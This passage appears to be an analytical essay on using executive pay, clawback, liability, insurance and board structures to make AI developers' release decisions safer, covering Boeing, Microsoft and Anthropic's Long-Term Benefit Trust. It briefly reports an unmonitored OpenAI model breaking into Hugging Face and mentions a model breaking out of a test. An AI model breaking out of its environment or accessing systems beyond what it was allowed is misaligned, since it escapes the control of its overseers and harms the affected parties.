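4. The employee moves time from the second task to the first, and a bigger bonus moves more of it.
5. If the second task matters enough, the employer does better with a small bonus or none, even if it can measure the first task perfectly.

Teachers were one of their examples. A school that pays for test scores may get better scores and less of everything the test leaves out. In simplified form, the best bonus rate *b* for the measured task is

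*b* = (*V*₁ − *k* × *V*₂) / (1 + *N*)

where *V*₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, *V*₂ is the value of an hour on the unmeasured one, and *k* is how much unmeasured time each extra measured hour displaces. *N* grows with the amount of luck in the measure and with the employee's dislike of risk. Suppose each extra measured hour displaces half an unmeasured one. If an unmeasured hour is worth more than twice as much as a measured one, *b* is negative, and any bonus at all makes things worse.

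An AI company can measure its revenue and release dates much more easily than how thoroughly it has looked for undiscovered dangerous abilities in its models. A chief executive's shares act as a very large bonus for revenue and releases, so weakening that incentive might do more for safety than adding a safety bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving one person the measurable tasks with strong incentives and another person the remaining tasks with a fixed salary. That is an argument for taking the threshold decision away from the chief executive altogether.

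### BP and Boeing after their disasters

BP had hired the Deepwater Horizon to drill its well. In October 2010 BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, told staff in the operating businesses that their fourth-quarter bonuses would depend only on safety. BP then returned to a mix of financial and safety measures, but it now counted leaks and serious process accidents as well as injuries, an improvement on Transocean's metrics. For 2015 it reported a loss of billions of dollars and raised Dudley's pay by about 20%, arguing that executives had beaten most of their targets. In April 2016, 59% of shareholder votes opposed the pay report.

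Boeing tied executive bonuses to product safety after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Reuters' *Boeing unveils new executive performance metrics tied to product safety* covered the first version of the plan in March 2021. Boeing also had a financial reason for the change. The Columbian noted that the company's finances were then so poor that bonuses might otherwise have dropped to zero. By 2022 Boeing had added climate and diversity goals, and all of these measures together determined 25% of the bonus.

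In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Dunshee (2024), in *How Boeing’s Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes*, quotes the company's response, which raised the weight of safety and quality in pay at the commercial aircraft division from 25% to 60%. The metrics included less rework, fewer jobs finished out of sequence and fewer employee injuries. They also included the delivery of 737 MAX aircraft built before 2023, which brings in cash whether or not it improves safety.

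Boeing's executives would also lose 25% of their three-year share awards if the company had not finished two tasks by the end of 2024, and all of them if it had not finished by the end of 2025. The tasks were a staff survey on safety culture and a set of limits that determine when an aircraft needs a safety assessment before it moves down the production line. The board also cut the share awards by about 22%, to match the fall in the share price since the accident, which reduced chief executive David Calhoun's award from $17 million to $13.25 million. He received no bonus for 2023, but Fortune (2024) still put his pay at $32.7 million.

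| Year | Financial measures | Safety, quality and other operational measures | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 75% | 25% | No bonus for the chief executive |
| 2024, commercial aircraft | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 2025, whole company | 80% | 20% | 131% |

The 2024 result shows that a safety metric can cost people money. The total payout was zero, so the 60% tied to safety and quality paid nothing, and Boeing's *2025 Investor Update* (2025) confirms that Calhoun got no bonus for 2024 either. In the same document, Boeing announced that it would return to mostly financial measures for 2025.

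Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) attributes 76 points of the 131% to cash flow, 40 to revenue, and 15 to the scorecard for safety and execution. If the scorecard had contributed nothing, executives would still have received 116% of their target. Calhoun's successor, Kelly Ortberg, had a target of $3 million, so the whole scorecard was worth about $450,000 to him. *Boeing CEO took home $9.4 million in 2025* (Catchpole, 2026) reports that he also received $17.5 million in shares that year. One safety achievement on the scorecard was the US aviation regulator's agreement to let Boeing build more 737 MAXs. That agreement is better evidence of safety than anything Boeing could certify for itself, but it's also a commercial success that the other 80% of the bonus already rewards.

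### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft's decision to tie executive pay to security is the closest precedent for a frontier developer, because the company trains its own AI models and holds a large stake in OpenAI. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department. In April 2024, a government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and blamed a culture that put speed to market ahead of security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In May, chief executive Satya Nadella told staff to put security "above all else", and the company said that executives' pay would depend partly on it. TechRadar's *Microsoft is tying executive pay to security performance* took this to mean "no bonuses for anyone" after a hack.

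Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus for the financial year that ended in June 2024, and received $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, because most of it was in shares, which had risen in value.

The new rules applied from the following year. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) gives financial results 70% of the weight in his cash bonus and operational performance 30%. The board scored the first at 117% and the second at 151.67%:

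0.7 × 117% + 0.3 × 151.67% ≈ 127.4%

Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella received a bonus of $9.56 million. According to the data site Fintool, security was one of three categories in the operational part of the bonus. That part scored 151.67%, a third of 455%, which suggests that the board scored the three categories separately and averaged them. If so, security determined about a tenth of the bonus, and a score of zero for it would have cost Nadella roughly $1.1 million out of total pay of $96.4 million.

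In July 2025, just after Microsoft's financial year had ended, attackers used a flaw in its SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations. Chief executive Satya Nadella's pay for the next year fell to $90.6 million, but Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* attributes the fall to weak revenue at Xbox, Microsoft's video games business.

### Hidden injuries and easy targets

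If a bonus depends on reported injuries, people can earn it by reporting fewer. In 2012 the US audit office GAO reviewed programmes that reward low injury rates and found little research on whether they suppress reports, though several experts thought they did. There is better evidence that injuries go unreported. In an earlier GAO survey, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said that company officials or workers had pressed them to undertreat injuries in order to hide them or make them look minor. In *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (2008), Tahira Probst and colleagues compared construction companies' official injury logs with medical claims. Companies where workers thought management took safety seriously had left out 47% of the injuries they should have logged, compared with 81% at companies where workers thought it did not.

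The figures therefore overstated safety most at the companies with the worst attitude to it. A bonus based on those figures would have overpaid the managers it was meant to discipline.

Bonuses for environmental and social goals have a different weakness: executives nearly always earn them. Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett found in *ESG Overperformance?* (2024) that among large US companies that disclosed their results, only about 2% reported that executives had missed all of these targets, compared with 22% for financial targets. Companies may be good at meeting such goals, but boards also set them more loosely and score them with more discretion. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita found in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022) that outsiders could almost never tell whether the goals gave chief executives a real incentive or just more pay.

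*Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (2023), a study by Shira Cohen and colleagues of companies in many countries, found that carbon emissions tended to fall at companies that tied executive pay to environmental, social and governance goals. But companies that already planned to cut emissions may have been more willing to adopt these goals, and emissions are easier to measure than the safety of a decision.

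### Metrics for an AI developer

An AI developer could base a bonus on several things it already records, and an executive could game each of them.

| Metric | How an executive could game it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Monitor less, or define an incident narrowly | An outside body defines and counts them |
| Dangerous-capability tests finished before release | Run quick, weak tests and mark them complete | Outside testers repeat a random sample |
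| Safeguard failures found by outsiders | Give outsiders little time or limited access | Fixed access for a fixed number of days |
| Time from discovery to report | Delay the moment when anyone officially "discovers" the problem | Start the clock at the first internal message or alert |
| Safety staff and computing budget | Relabel other teams as safety teams | Count only people who work on a published list of tasks |

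Incident counts are probably the worst safety outcome to tie pay to, though they are the obvious choice, because they can penalize better monitoring. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and its new monitoring system will presumably find incidents that would otherwise go unnoticed. Under a bonus for few incidents, the executive who approved that system would spend more on computing and also lose pay. The count also depends on who keeps it, since OpenAI's own list of incidents would no doubt be shorter than the California attorney general's.

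The staffing metric has a similar problem. OpenAI and the press disagree about whether the company's Preparedness team still exists, so they will not agree on how many people work in it.

Tying pay to the number of safeguard failures that outsiders find is more promising, because the company doesn't produce that number by itself. But a company that invites many skilled testers will look worse than one that invites a few, so the metric only works if a third party decides how many testers take part.

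### Paying for results, procedures or candour

Paying for safety outcomes is attractive because outcomes are what matter. However, serious incidents are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence that the chief executive was careful. Suppose a careless chief executive has a 5% chance of a serious incident in any year and a careful one has a 2% chance. A $1 million bonus for an incident-free year is worth $950,000 on average to the careless one and $980,000 to the careful one, so being careful earns only $30,000 more.

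Procedures are easier to reward than outcomes. A board can check whether the staff finished a test or a survey by the deadline, and the executive can't blame bad luck. Boeing's two conditions both rewarded procedures. The risk is that executives will aim only to complete the procedure. Boeing's executives, for example, met the first condition by running a survey of safety culture, whatever the answers were.

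Candour may be the best of these to reward, because it is the most useful to a board that depends on the chief executive for information. US pilots have had a scheme that rewards it since the 1970s. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA generally escapes the penalty. Waiving the penalty avoids the many trivial reports that paying for each one would bring.

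A bonus could also reward honest forecasts. Before each release, the chief executive would write down *p*, the probability that outside testers will defeat the model's safeguards within 90 days. Afterwards he would receive the bonus multiplied by

1 − (*p* − *x*)²

where *x* is 1 if the testers succeed and 0 if they fail. Under this formula he does best on average by writing down what he really believes. If he thinks the chance is 30% and writes 30%, he can expect 79% of the bonus. If he writes 5% to reassure the board, he can expect about 73%. The directors would see the number before they decided anything, and after a few releases they would know how far to trust it. But on a $1 million bonus the false number costs him only about $62,500, and a founder who wants an early release might gladly pay that.

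A board can also change how its safety measure affects the bonus. Boeing added its 2025 scorecard to the financial score. If it had multiplied the two, a scorecard at three-quarters of its full value would have cut the financial result of 145% to about 109%, and a scorecard of zero would have cancelled the bonus. Multiplying stops executives from making up for poor safety with good sales, but it also raises the reward for hiding a failure.

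### What a bonus could change at Anthropic and OpenAI

If Dario Amodei received a safety bonus as large as his salary, a delay that took 5% off Anthropic's share price would still cost him about 1,500 times as much on paper. By Holmström and Milgrom's argument, a bonus so small relative to his shares should barely change how he divides his attention.

Sam Altman has said he owns no equity in OpenAI, so a safety bonus would face less competition from his other financial interests. But it would be odd to give a chief executive a new financial stake in safety test results while he still appoints the panel that judges them. A safety bonus would make more sense if an outside body scored the results.

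The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls for companies that sign it to give staff incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, but the companies choose what form those incentives take.

Bonuses probably matter more for staff below the chief executive. The people who run dangerous-capability tests may hold shares too, but their stakes are far smaller, so a few tens of thousands of dollars could affect their decisions. A developer could start by removing release dates and revenue from their bonus targets and their managers'. It would then not need a safety metric for them, and nobody would lose bonus money by asking for another month of tests.

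## Why pay cannot price a catastrophe

Bonuses, deferred awards and forfeiture clauses work by making someone poorer after a bad outcome, so they stop working once he has nothing left to lose. Shavell (1986) analyzed this limit for people and companies that cause accidents in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone is judgment proof if he cannot pay the damages a court awards against him. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will be only as careful as if the harm were $30,000, because he cannot lose more than that.

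In Shavell's account, a company with too few assets to cover the harm it could cause makes two mistakes. It takes on activities it should avoid, like an electricity company worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage, and it spends too little on safety once the plant is running. An AI developer could likewise release a model it should have held back, or release it with weak safeguards. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, applies the argument to AI in the magazine Noema. If a model killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the model might kill more.

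### A founder's limit and everyone else's

Suppose a founder holds $20 billion of shares, and releasing a model now instead of after more tests would add $1 billion to their value. A catastrophe would leave him with nothing. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, he does better on average by releasing when

(1 − *p*) × $21 billion > $20 billion, so *p* < 1/21, or about 4.8%.

Now suppose the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, and a safe release would bring everyone together, including customers, $100 billion of benefit. Release is worthwhile for them only when

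(1 − *p*) × $100 billion > *p* × $10 trillion, so *p* < 1/101, or about 1%.

At a 3% risk, the founder gains $370 million on average by releasing, while everyone together loses $203 billion.

His limit would fall to 1% if a catastrophe cost him $100 billion, but that is five times what he has. It would also fall to about 1% if releasing now earned him only $200 million. Capping a founder's gains can therefore lower his limit to a level that threatening his shares cannot.

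These sums count every dollar the same, which is unfair to the founder. Someone with $20 billion would hardly notice gaining another billion, but he would certainly notice losing everything. If he had another $10 million outside the company, and each doubling of his wealth mattered equally to him, he would release only when the risk was below about 0.6%, which is stricter than the 1% limit for everyone together. But his limit would stay the same however bad the catastrophe, whereas the limit for everyone would fall to 0.1% if the harm were $100 trillion.

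Clawback hardly changes the founder's limit, because his shares would be worthless after such an event anyway. It could still recover money he had already taken out, such as the $280 million Dario Amodei received for selling shares in Anthropic's listing. In the example, recovering that amount would lower the limit from 4.76% to 4.70%. The forfeiture clause sketched earlier works for smaller disasters, where the company survives and its shares still have value.

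### Extinction, rare events and disputed odds

If a catastrophe kills everyone, nobody is left to pay or to collect. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that governments could not pay for such a loss either, so a state guarantee doesn't help.

Rare events also leave little record on which to base pay. It would take about 300 comparable releases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident, from the record alone, that the chance of catastrophe is below 1% per release. No developer has made that many, and earlier releases aren't comparable because each new model is more capable than the last.

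The parties may also disagree about the odds, and a penalty influences a chief executive only according to the odds he believes. If the true risk is 3% but he puts it at 0.1%, a $20 billion penalty deters him about as much as a certain loss of $20 million, which is far less than the $1 billion he has to gain. The penalty would have to be about $1 trillion to stop him.

This matters more in AI than it might elsewhere. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists overconfidence and the winner's curse among the distortions in the AI industry. The winner's curse is the tendency for the highest bidder to be the one who has most overestimated the value of what is being sold. Similarly, when several companies judge the same danger, the one that underestimates it most is the most likely to go ahead.

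Finally, taking money back from an executive does little for the people he has harmed. When a bank claws back a bonus, the money goes to the bank. Even if a founder's whole $20 billion kept its value and went to the victims, it would cover 0.2% of a $10 trillion harm.

### The chief executive would die too

An obvious objection is that a chief executive's interests already match the public's, because in the worst case he and his family die with everyone else, so there is no conflict for pay to correct.

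The economist Charles Jones has modelled how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who weighs everyone's welfare equally. Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year. With AI it grows by 10%, but there is a one-off chance δ that everyone dies. If *U*₀ is total welfare without AI and *U*₁ is total welfare with it, the planner goes ahead when

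(1 − δ) × *U*₁ > *U*₀.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is 2 or 3, welfare cannot rise above a ceiling, however much consumption grows. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that Jones's planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, and the death rate halves | Unlimited consumption at once |
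|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In every row, the bad outcome kills everyone, but the acceptable risk in the first column varies by a factor of 18. Two people who would die in the same catastrophe can therefore disagree about whether to take the gamble.

Part of the model supports the objection. Rich people already consume so much that more growth adds little to their welfare, so Jones concludes that they should be less willing to gamble than poor people. If only consumption mattered, a founder with $20 billion should be one of the most cautious people alive. However, longer life counts for far more in the model than consumption, because it is measured in the same units as the risk of death. A chief executive who expects AI to cure most diseases could sincerely accept a one-in-four risk.

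Giving much more weight to people in the distant future can also make the planner either much more careful or much less. With γ at 2, it lowers the extinction risk he would accept for unlimited consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would be a greater loss. But if AI also halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer.

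A chief executive who thinks only of his own lifetime would lose a few decades in a catastrophe. If, in the earlier example, he values his own life at $10 billion, a thousand times the typical figure Jones gives for a 40-year-old American, the highest risk he would accept falls from 4.8% to 3.2% (1 in 31). That is still about three times the limit for everyone together. He would indeed count his own death, but not the other eight billion unless he cares about them for their own sake.

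Jones also leaves out rivals, and a chief executive can't. If he believes that another company will release an equally dangerous model anyway, with probability *q*, then holding back removes only part of the danger. With his own life included, he releases when

*p* < 1 / (31 − 30*q*).

If he is 90% sure that a rival would go ahead, he accepts a risk of up to 25%. He might be right about the rival, but if the heads of several companies each reason this way, together they can run a risk that none of them would accept alone. Anthropic gave a version of this reasoning when it dropped its pledge to stop regardless of what its competitors did.

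The table probably also overstates the acceptable risk for a single release. Jones's planner chooses between using AI and never using it, whereas a threshold decision is usually between releasing now and releasing a few months later. Getting the benefits a few months sooner is worth far less than getting them at all, so it justifies much less risk. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the danger.

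### Charging for near misses

One reply is to charge for near-catastrophes, which happen more often than catastrophes and leave somebody able to pay. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) uses nuclear power as a precedent and proposes making AI developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have". Developers would have to pay even if nobody could prove they were careless.

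A founder's contract could use the same idea. Suppose near misses are ten times as likely as catastrophes. At a 1% risk of catastrophe, the founder in the example gains nothing by releasing if each near miss costs him $7.9 billion:

0.99 × $1 billion − 0.01 × $20 billion − 0.10 × $7.9 billion = 0

He could pay that charge, although he could never pay $100 billion after a catastrophe. The charge is about 24 times the value of the four million shares he would lose for a break-in under the sample clause. But nobody knows the true ratio of near misses to catastrophes. If it is only two to one, the charge has to be $39.5 billion, which is also more than he has. A charge of several billion dollars would also give him a strong reason to hide a near miss, and bonuses based on incident counts have the same problem.

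### Punitive damages for harm that has not happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a harm small enough for the developer to pay for, courts should add punitive damages for the much larger harm that the developer risked. Courts award punitive damages to punish or deter, on top of the ordinary damages that compensate a victim for a loss.

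Suppose a release carries a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $10 billion, and the developer expects to pay $100 million in ordinary claims. Under a simplified version of his formula, the court would add $100 of punitive damages to each $1 of ordinary damages, so a victim with a $2 million claim would receive another $200 million.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains which precautions this rewards. If the developer halves its ordinary claims but not the catastrophic risk, the multiplier doubles and the expected punitive bill stays at $10 billion. Halving the catastrophic risk halves the bill. The full version also gives more weight to harms closely tied to the catastrophic risk, so a model that breaks out of a test should count for much more than one that gives bad tax advice.

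US law is a long way from this. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's argument, identifies two obstacles: victims must prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards significantly above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, but the example needs an award of a hundred times.

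Weil would replace negligence with strict liability, but Shavell's analysis shows that this can weaken a company's incentive to take care. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing, so even one that couldn't pay the full damages can have good reason to take care. Under strict liability, care only makes damages less likely, and a company that couldn't pay them in full has less reason to avoid them. However, a court applying a negligence rule has to know what proper care would have been, which is hard to determine for a kind of model nobody has built before.

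Besides his constitutional objection to the punitive damages, Trout doubts that courts could find harms closely enough related to the catastrophic risk or estimate the relationship consistently. He also suspects that developers would benefit more from spending on good lawyers than on safety research. Weil himself concedes in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that a developer might train away the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. That would also remove the warning those failures gave.

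*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view that lawsuits should only fill gaps until regulators arrive. *Litigating Catastrophe*, a law review article, is more cautious. It argues that lawsuits make society safer when no regulation covers the risk and the suit targets both the party creating the risk and its underlying cause, but that they may make a catastrophe more likely under the opposite conditions.

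### Insurance and fees in advance

A charge that a company pays before releasing a model does not depend on anyone surviving or staying solvent. Insurance premiums share this advantage, but a company that could not pay for the harm it might cause has little reason to buy enough cover. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought cover for $100,000 of harm would spend seven-tenths of his premium on losses he would never have had to bear.

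Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most US states do for drivers. The premium then reflects the whole expected harm, so a company takes on a dangerous activity only if the activity is worth the premium. The effect on safety precautions is less certain. Shavell gives the example of a utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover for its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may train them less, since the insurer now pays for accidents. The same difficulty would arise with AI, because an insurer can check that a developer ran its tests much more easily than it can judge whether the tests covered the right dangers.

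Governments could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can shut out companies that ought to be allowed to operate. In AI, it would favour the richest developers, which are not necessarily the safest.

Trout's 2025 article proposes compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophes, ideally from one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owns. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which he says did not fund the research. He also cites evidence against his proposal, including insurers that underpriced their premiums to win customers and others that encouraged clients to hide information. Weil has moved in the same direction. According to Harvard College (2026),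 which advertised a talk by him in February, he now combines strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

No insurer could pay for a $10 trillion harm, and a policy that covers $100 billion of it prices only 1%. For the rest, Trout's 2024 paper suggests a compulsory government fee for each large training run. The government would survey experts on the probability of various disasters and base the fee on their answers. Each expert would earn more for an answer that proved more common than the experts had predicted, which under certain assumptions makes honesty the best strategy. Developers would also take part, but the government could exclude a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee.

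In the earlier example, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $10 billion, the same as Weil's expected punitive damages. But the developer would pay it in advance whether or not anything went wrong, so it could not avoid the fee by hiding an incident. The size of the fee would depend on experts' estimates, and experts may be as divided as everyone else about the odds. The US government used to charge nuclear operators for similar protection according to each plant's power output, so the charge gave them no reason to run a plant more safely once they had built it.

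### What happened when bankers could lose less

The company pays premiums, fees and damages, but historical evidence suggests that it also matters whether its managers can lose their own property. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies banks in New England between 1867 and 1880, when bankers could be personally liable for their banks' losses. Traditionally, much of what a wife owned passed to her husband when they married, so his creditors could take it. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. A banker who married a rich woman after the change could have much less at stake than one who had done so a few years earlier.

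Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit their losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878. Newly married bankers may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as age. But the effects were largest for bankers whose liability had fallen most, which makes the new laws the more likely explanation.

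This seems to contradict the finding that bank chiefs with large shareholdings did no better in 2008. One explanation is that shares reward a successful gamble and punish a failed one, whereas personal liability only adds to the loss. The result is encouraging for ordinary failures, which were small enough that a nineteenth-century banker's household could help pay for them, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophes. Nearly all of an AI founder's wealth is in his company, so making him liable for everything he owns would add little to what he already stands to lose.

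### Who would bear each charge

| Charge | Who pays first | Effect on a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeiting shares after a catastrophe | The executive | Almost none, since the shares are already worthless |
| Forfeiting shares after a near miss | The executive | Strong if he owns shares |
| Punitive damages | The company | Through the value of his shares |
| Compulsory insurance or a government fee | The company, in advance | Through the value of his shares |
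| Personal liability | The executive | Up to everything he owns, unless somebody insures him |
| Prison | The executive | Does not depend on his wealth |

A founder who owns shares bears part of any charge on the company. If he owns 3% and a court orders the company to pay $10 billion, his shares lose about $300 million. He also receives 3% of any profit from the release, so the charge and the profit are in the same proportion for him as for the company. A chief executive without shares would lose no money directly from the same award, though he might lose his job.

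Personal liability applies even to a chief executive who owns no shares, but companies routinely buy insurance, at their shareholders' expense, that covers their directors' and officers' legal costs and damages. A law meant to make executives careful would have to ban this insurance, much as British bankers must promise not to insure themselves against bonus cuts.

Shavell's last resort for people with too little to lose is criminal punishment, because even someone who owns nothing can be imprisoned. Imprisonment is expensive, and after the very worst outcome no court would be left to impose it. The threat of prison might still deter a chief executive from ignoring a clear warning of a less severe disaster. But it would also give him a reason not to write down his doubts, which the directors who are supposed to check his decisions need to know about.

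## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Bonuses, forfeiture clauses and insurance premiums all leave the safety decision with a chief executive who has money at stake. Since 2023, Anthropic has also been giving power to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company and elect most of the directors who supervise its chief executive, Dario Amodei. With one narrow exception, the trustees can stop a release only through the board, and the founders have several ways to resist them.

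### A shareholder with nothing to gain

When it announced the trust, Anthropic argued that ordinary company law gives directors little reason to protect the public. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, but the general public cannot, even if the company's product endangers it. Only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, including at a public benefit corporation. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder".

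The trust owns one Class T share. The share has no economic value and the trustees cannot sell it, but it lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. They cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that, under the prospectus, they have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the trust's legal design, which the three helped draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as children who inherit money, and they can sue a trustee who breaks the rules. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which Delaware allows. It has no beneficiaries and serves a goal, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Someone else therefore has to be able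 to enforce its rules, and the trust agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but not to the public.

Critics suspected that shareholders could use this right to control the trustees. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), a post from the website AI Lab Watch, reports an independent person's opinion that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the trust's rules. Its author welcomed this opinion but had not verified it.

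The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and since then the sitting trustees have chosen new ones. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, and consider their views, before appointing anyone. Each trustee serves a one-year term, so the others decide each year whether to reappoint them.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the expense would clearly outweigh the benefit. It also has to warn the trustees before it takes certain actions. loops gives two examples from the company's charter as it stood in October 2026, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the shares. The 2024 charter required five days' warning of a share transfer. Neither example covers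 the release of a model to customers.

### The slow route to a board majority

In 2023 the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and that number was due to rise to two and then three. The charter set the deadline for the rise to three at 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A reader of the AI Lab Watch post pointed out that Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, so the trust could probably have elected a majority during 2025.

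The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan. He joined Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Jay Kreps, giving the trust's appointees four of the seven seats. Kreps resigned in May, and loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. The trust had still not replaced him on 7 October, so its majority had lasted only a few weeks. After that, the board had three trust appointees and three other directors.

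The trustees themselves have changed almost completely. The first five were:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND
- Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action
- Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety
- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

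Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and for some time nobody replaced either of them. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees in October, and Cuéllar is not among them: Shah, who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. The fifth seat was empty.

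Shah is the only trustee left from 2023. High turnover makes it hard for a supervisory body to remember what the company promised two years earlier, and Anthropic's safety framework changed a great deal in that time.

### The founders' share and the seventh director

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. When the company listed in November, it had five classes of stock.

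| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
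| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share gives the founders control over general shareholder votes and over the election of every director the trust does not choose. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for its investors to give them a direct voice on the board "into the future". The founders now have the deciding vote on who fills that seat.

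The founders vote among themselves on how to use the share. Each has one vote, according to Financial Express, and without a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Issuing more stock does not dilute the 50.1%. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could still control a majority of the votes in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

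The trust's board majority is also weaker than it sounds. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly machine-written summary of a CTV News report, says the trust can elect only three directors outright. The trust nominates a seventh, who may hold the deciding vote, but can neither appoint nor remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The summary is not a strong source for a point this important, though Anthropic wrote in its prospectus only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors.

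Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group elects most of the board. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominating committee. So the trust's power over the board lets a founder help decide whether the trust gets its fourth director.

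This makes Kreps's empty seat matter more. Before the listing, the charter as loops describes it let the trust elect four directors, with no mention of a committee's consent. If the seat was still empty when the company listed, the trust may have lost its chance to fill it on its own.

Both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, are the trust's directors. The committee is Anthropic's closest equivalent to the special committee discussed under recusal, but it supervises the chief executive's safety decisions rather than making them.

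### What happens if the trustees oppose a release

Suppose Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide that a new model is safe enough to release in three weeks, and the trustees disagree.

1. The trustees have to find out, and under Anthropic's policy they hear only after the decision. They can then ask for the test results, but they have no testing staff of their own to interpret them unless Anthropic agrees to provide the resources.
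2. They tell the chief executive and the board what they think. Anthropic describes advising both as part of the trust's job. Nobody has to take the advice.
3. They check why Anthropic considers the release acceptable. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the trustees can refuse the approval that the policy then requires.
4. Otherwise they ask their directors to stop the release. The directors could meet within days, but if the seventh seat is empty, three votes out of six are not enough. In a tie the release would go ahead, because the chief executive has already approved it.
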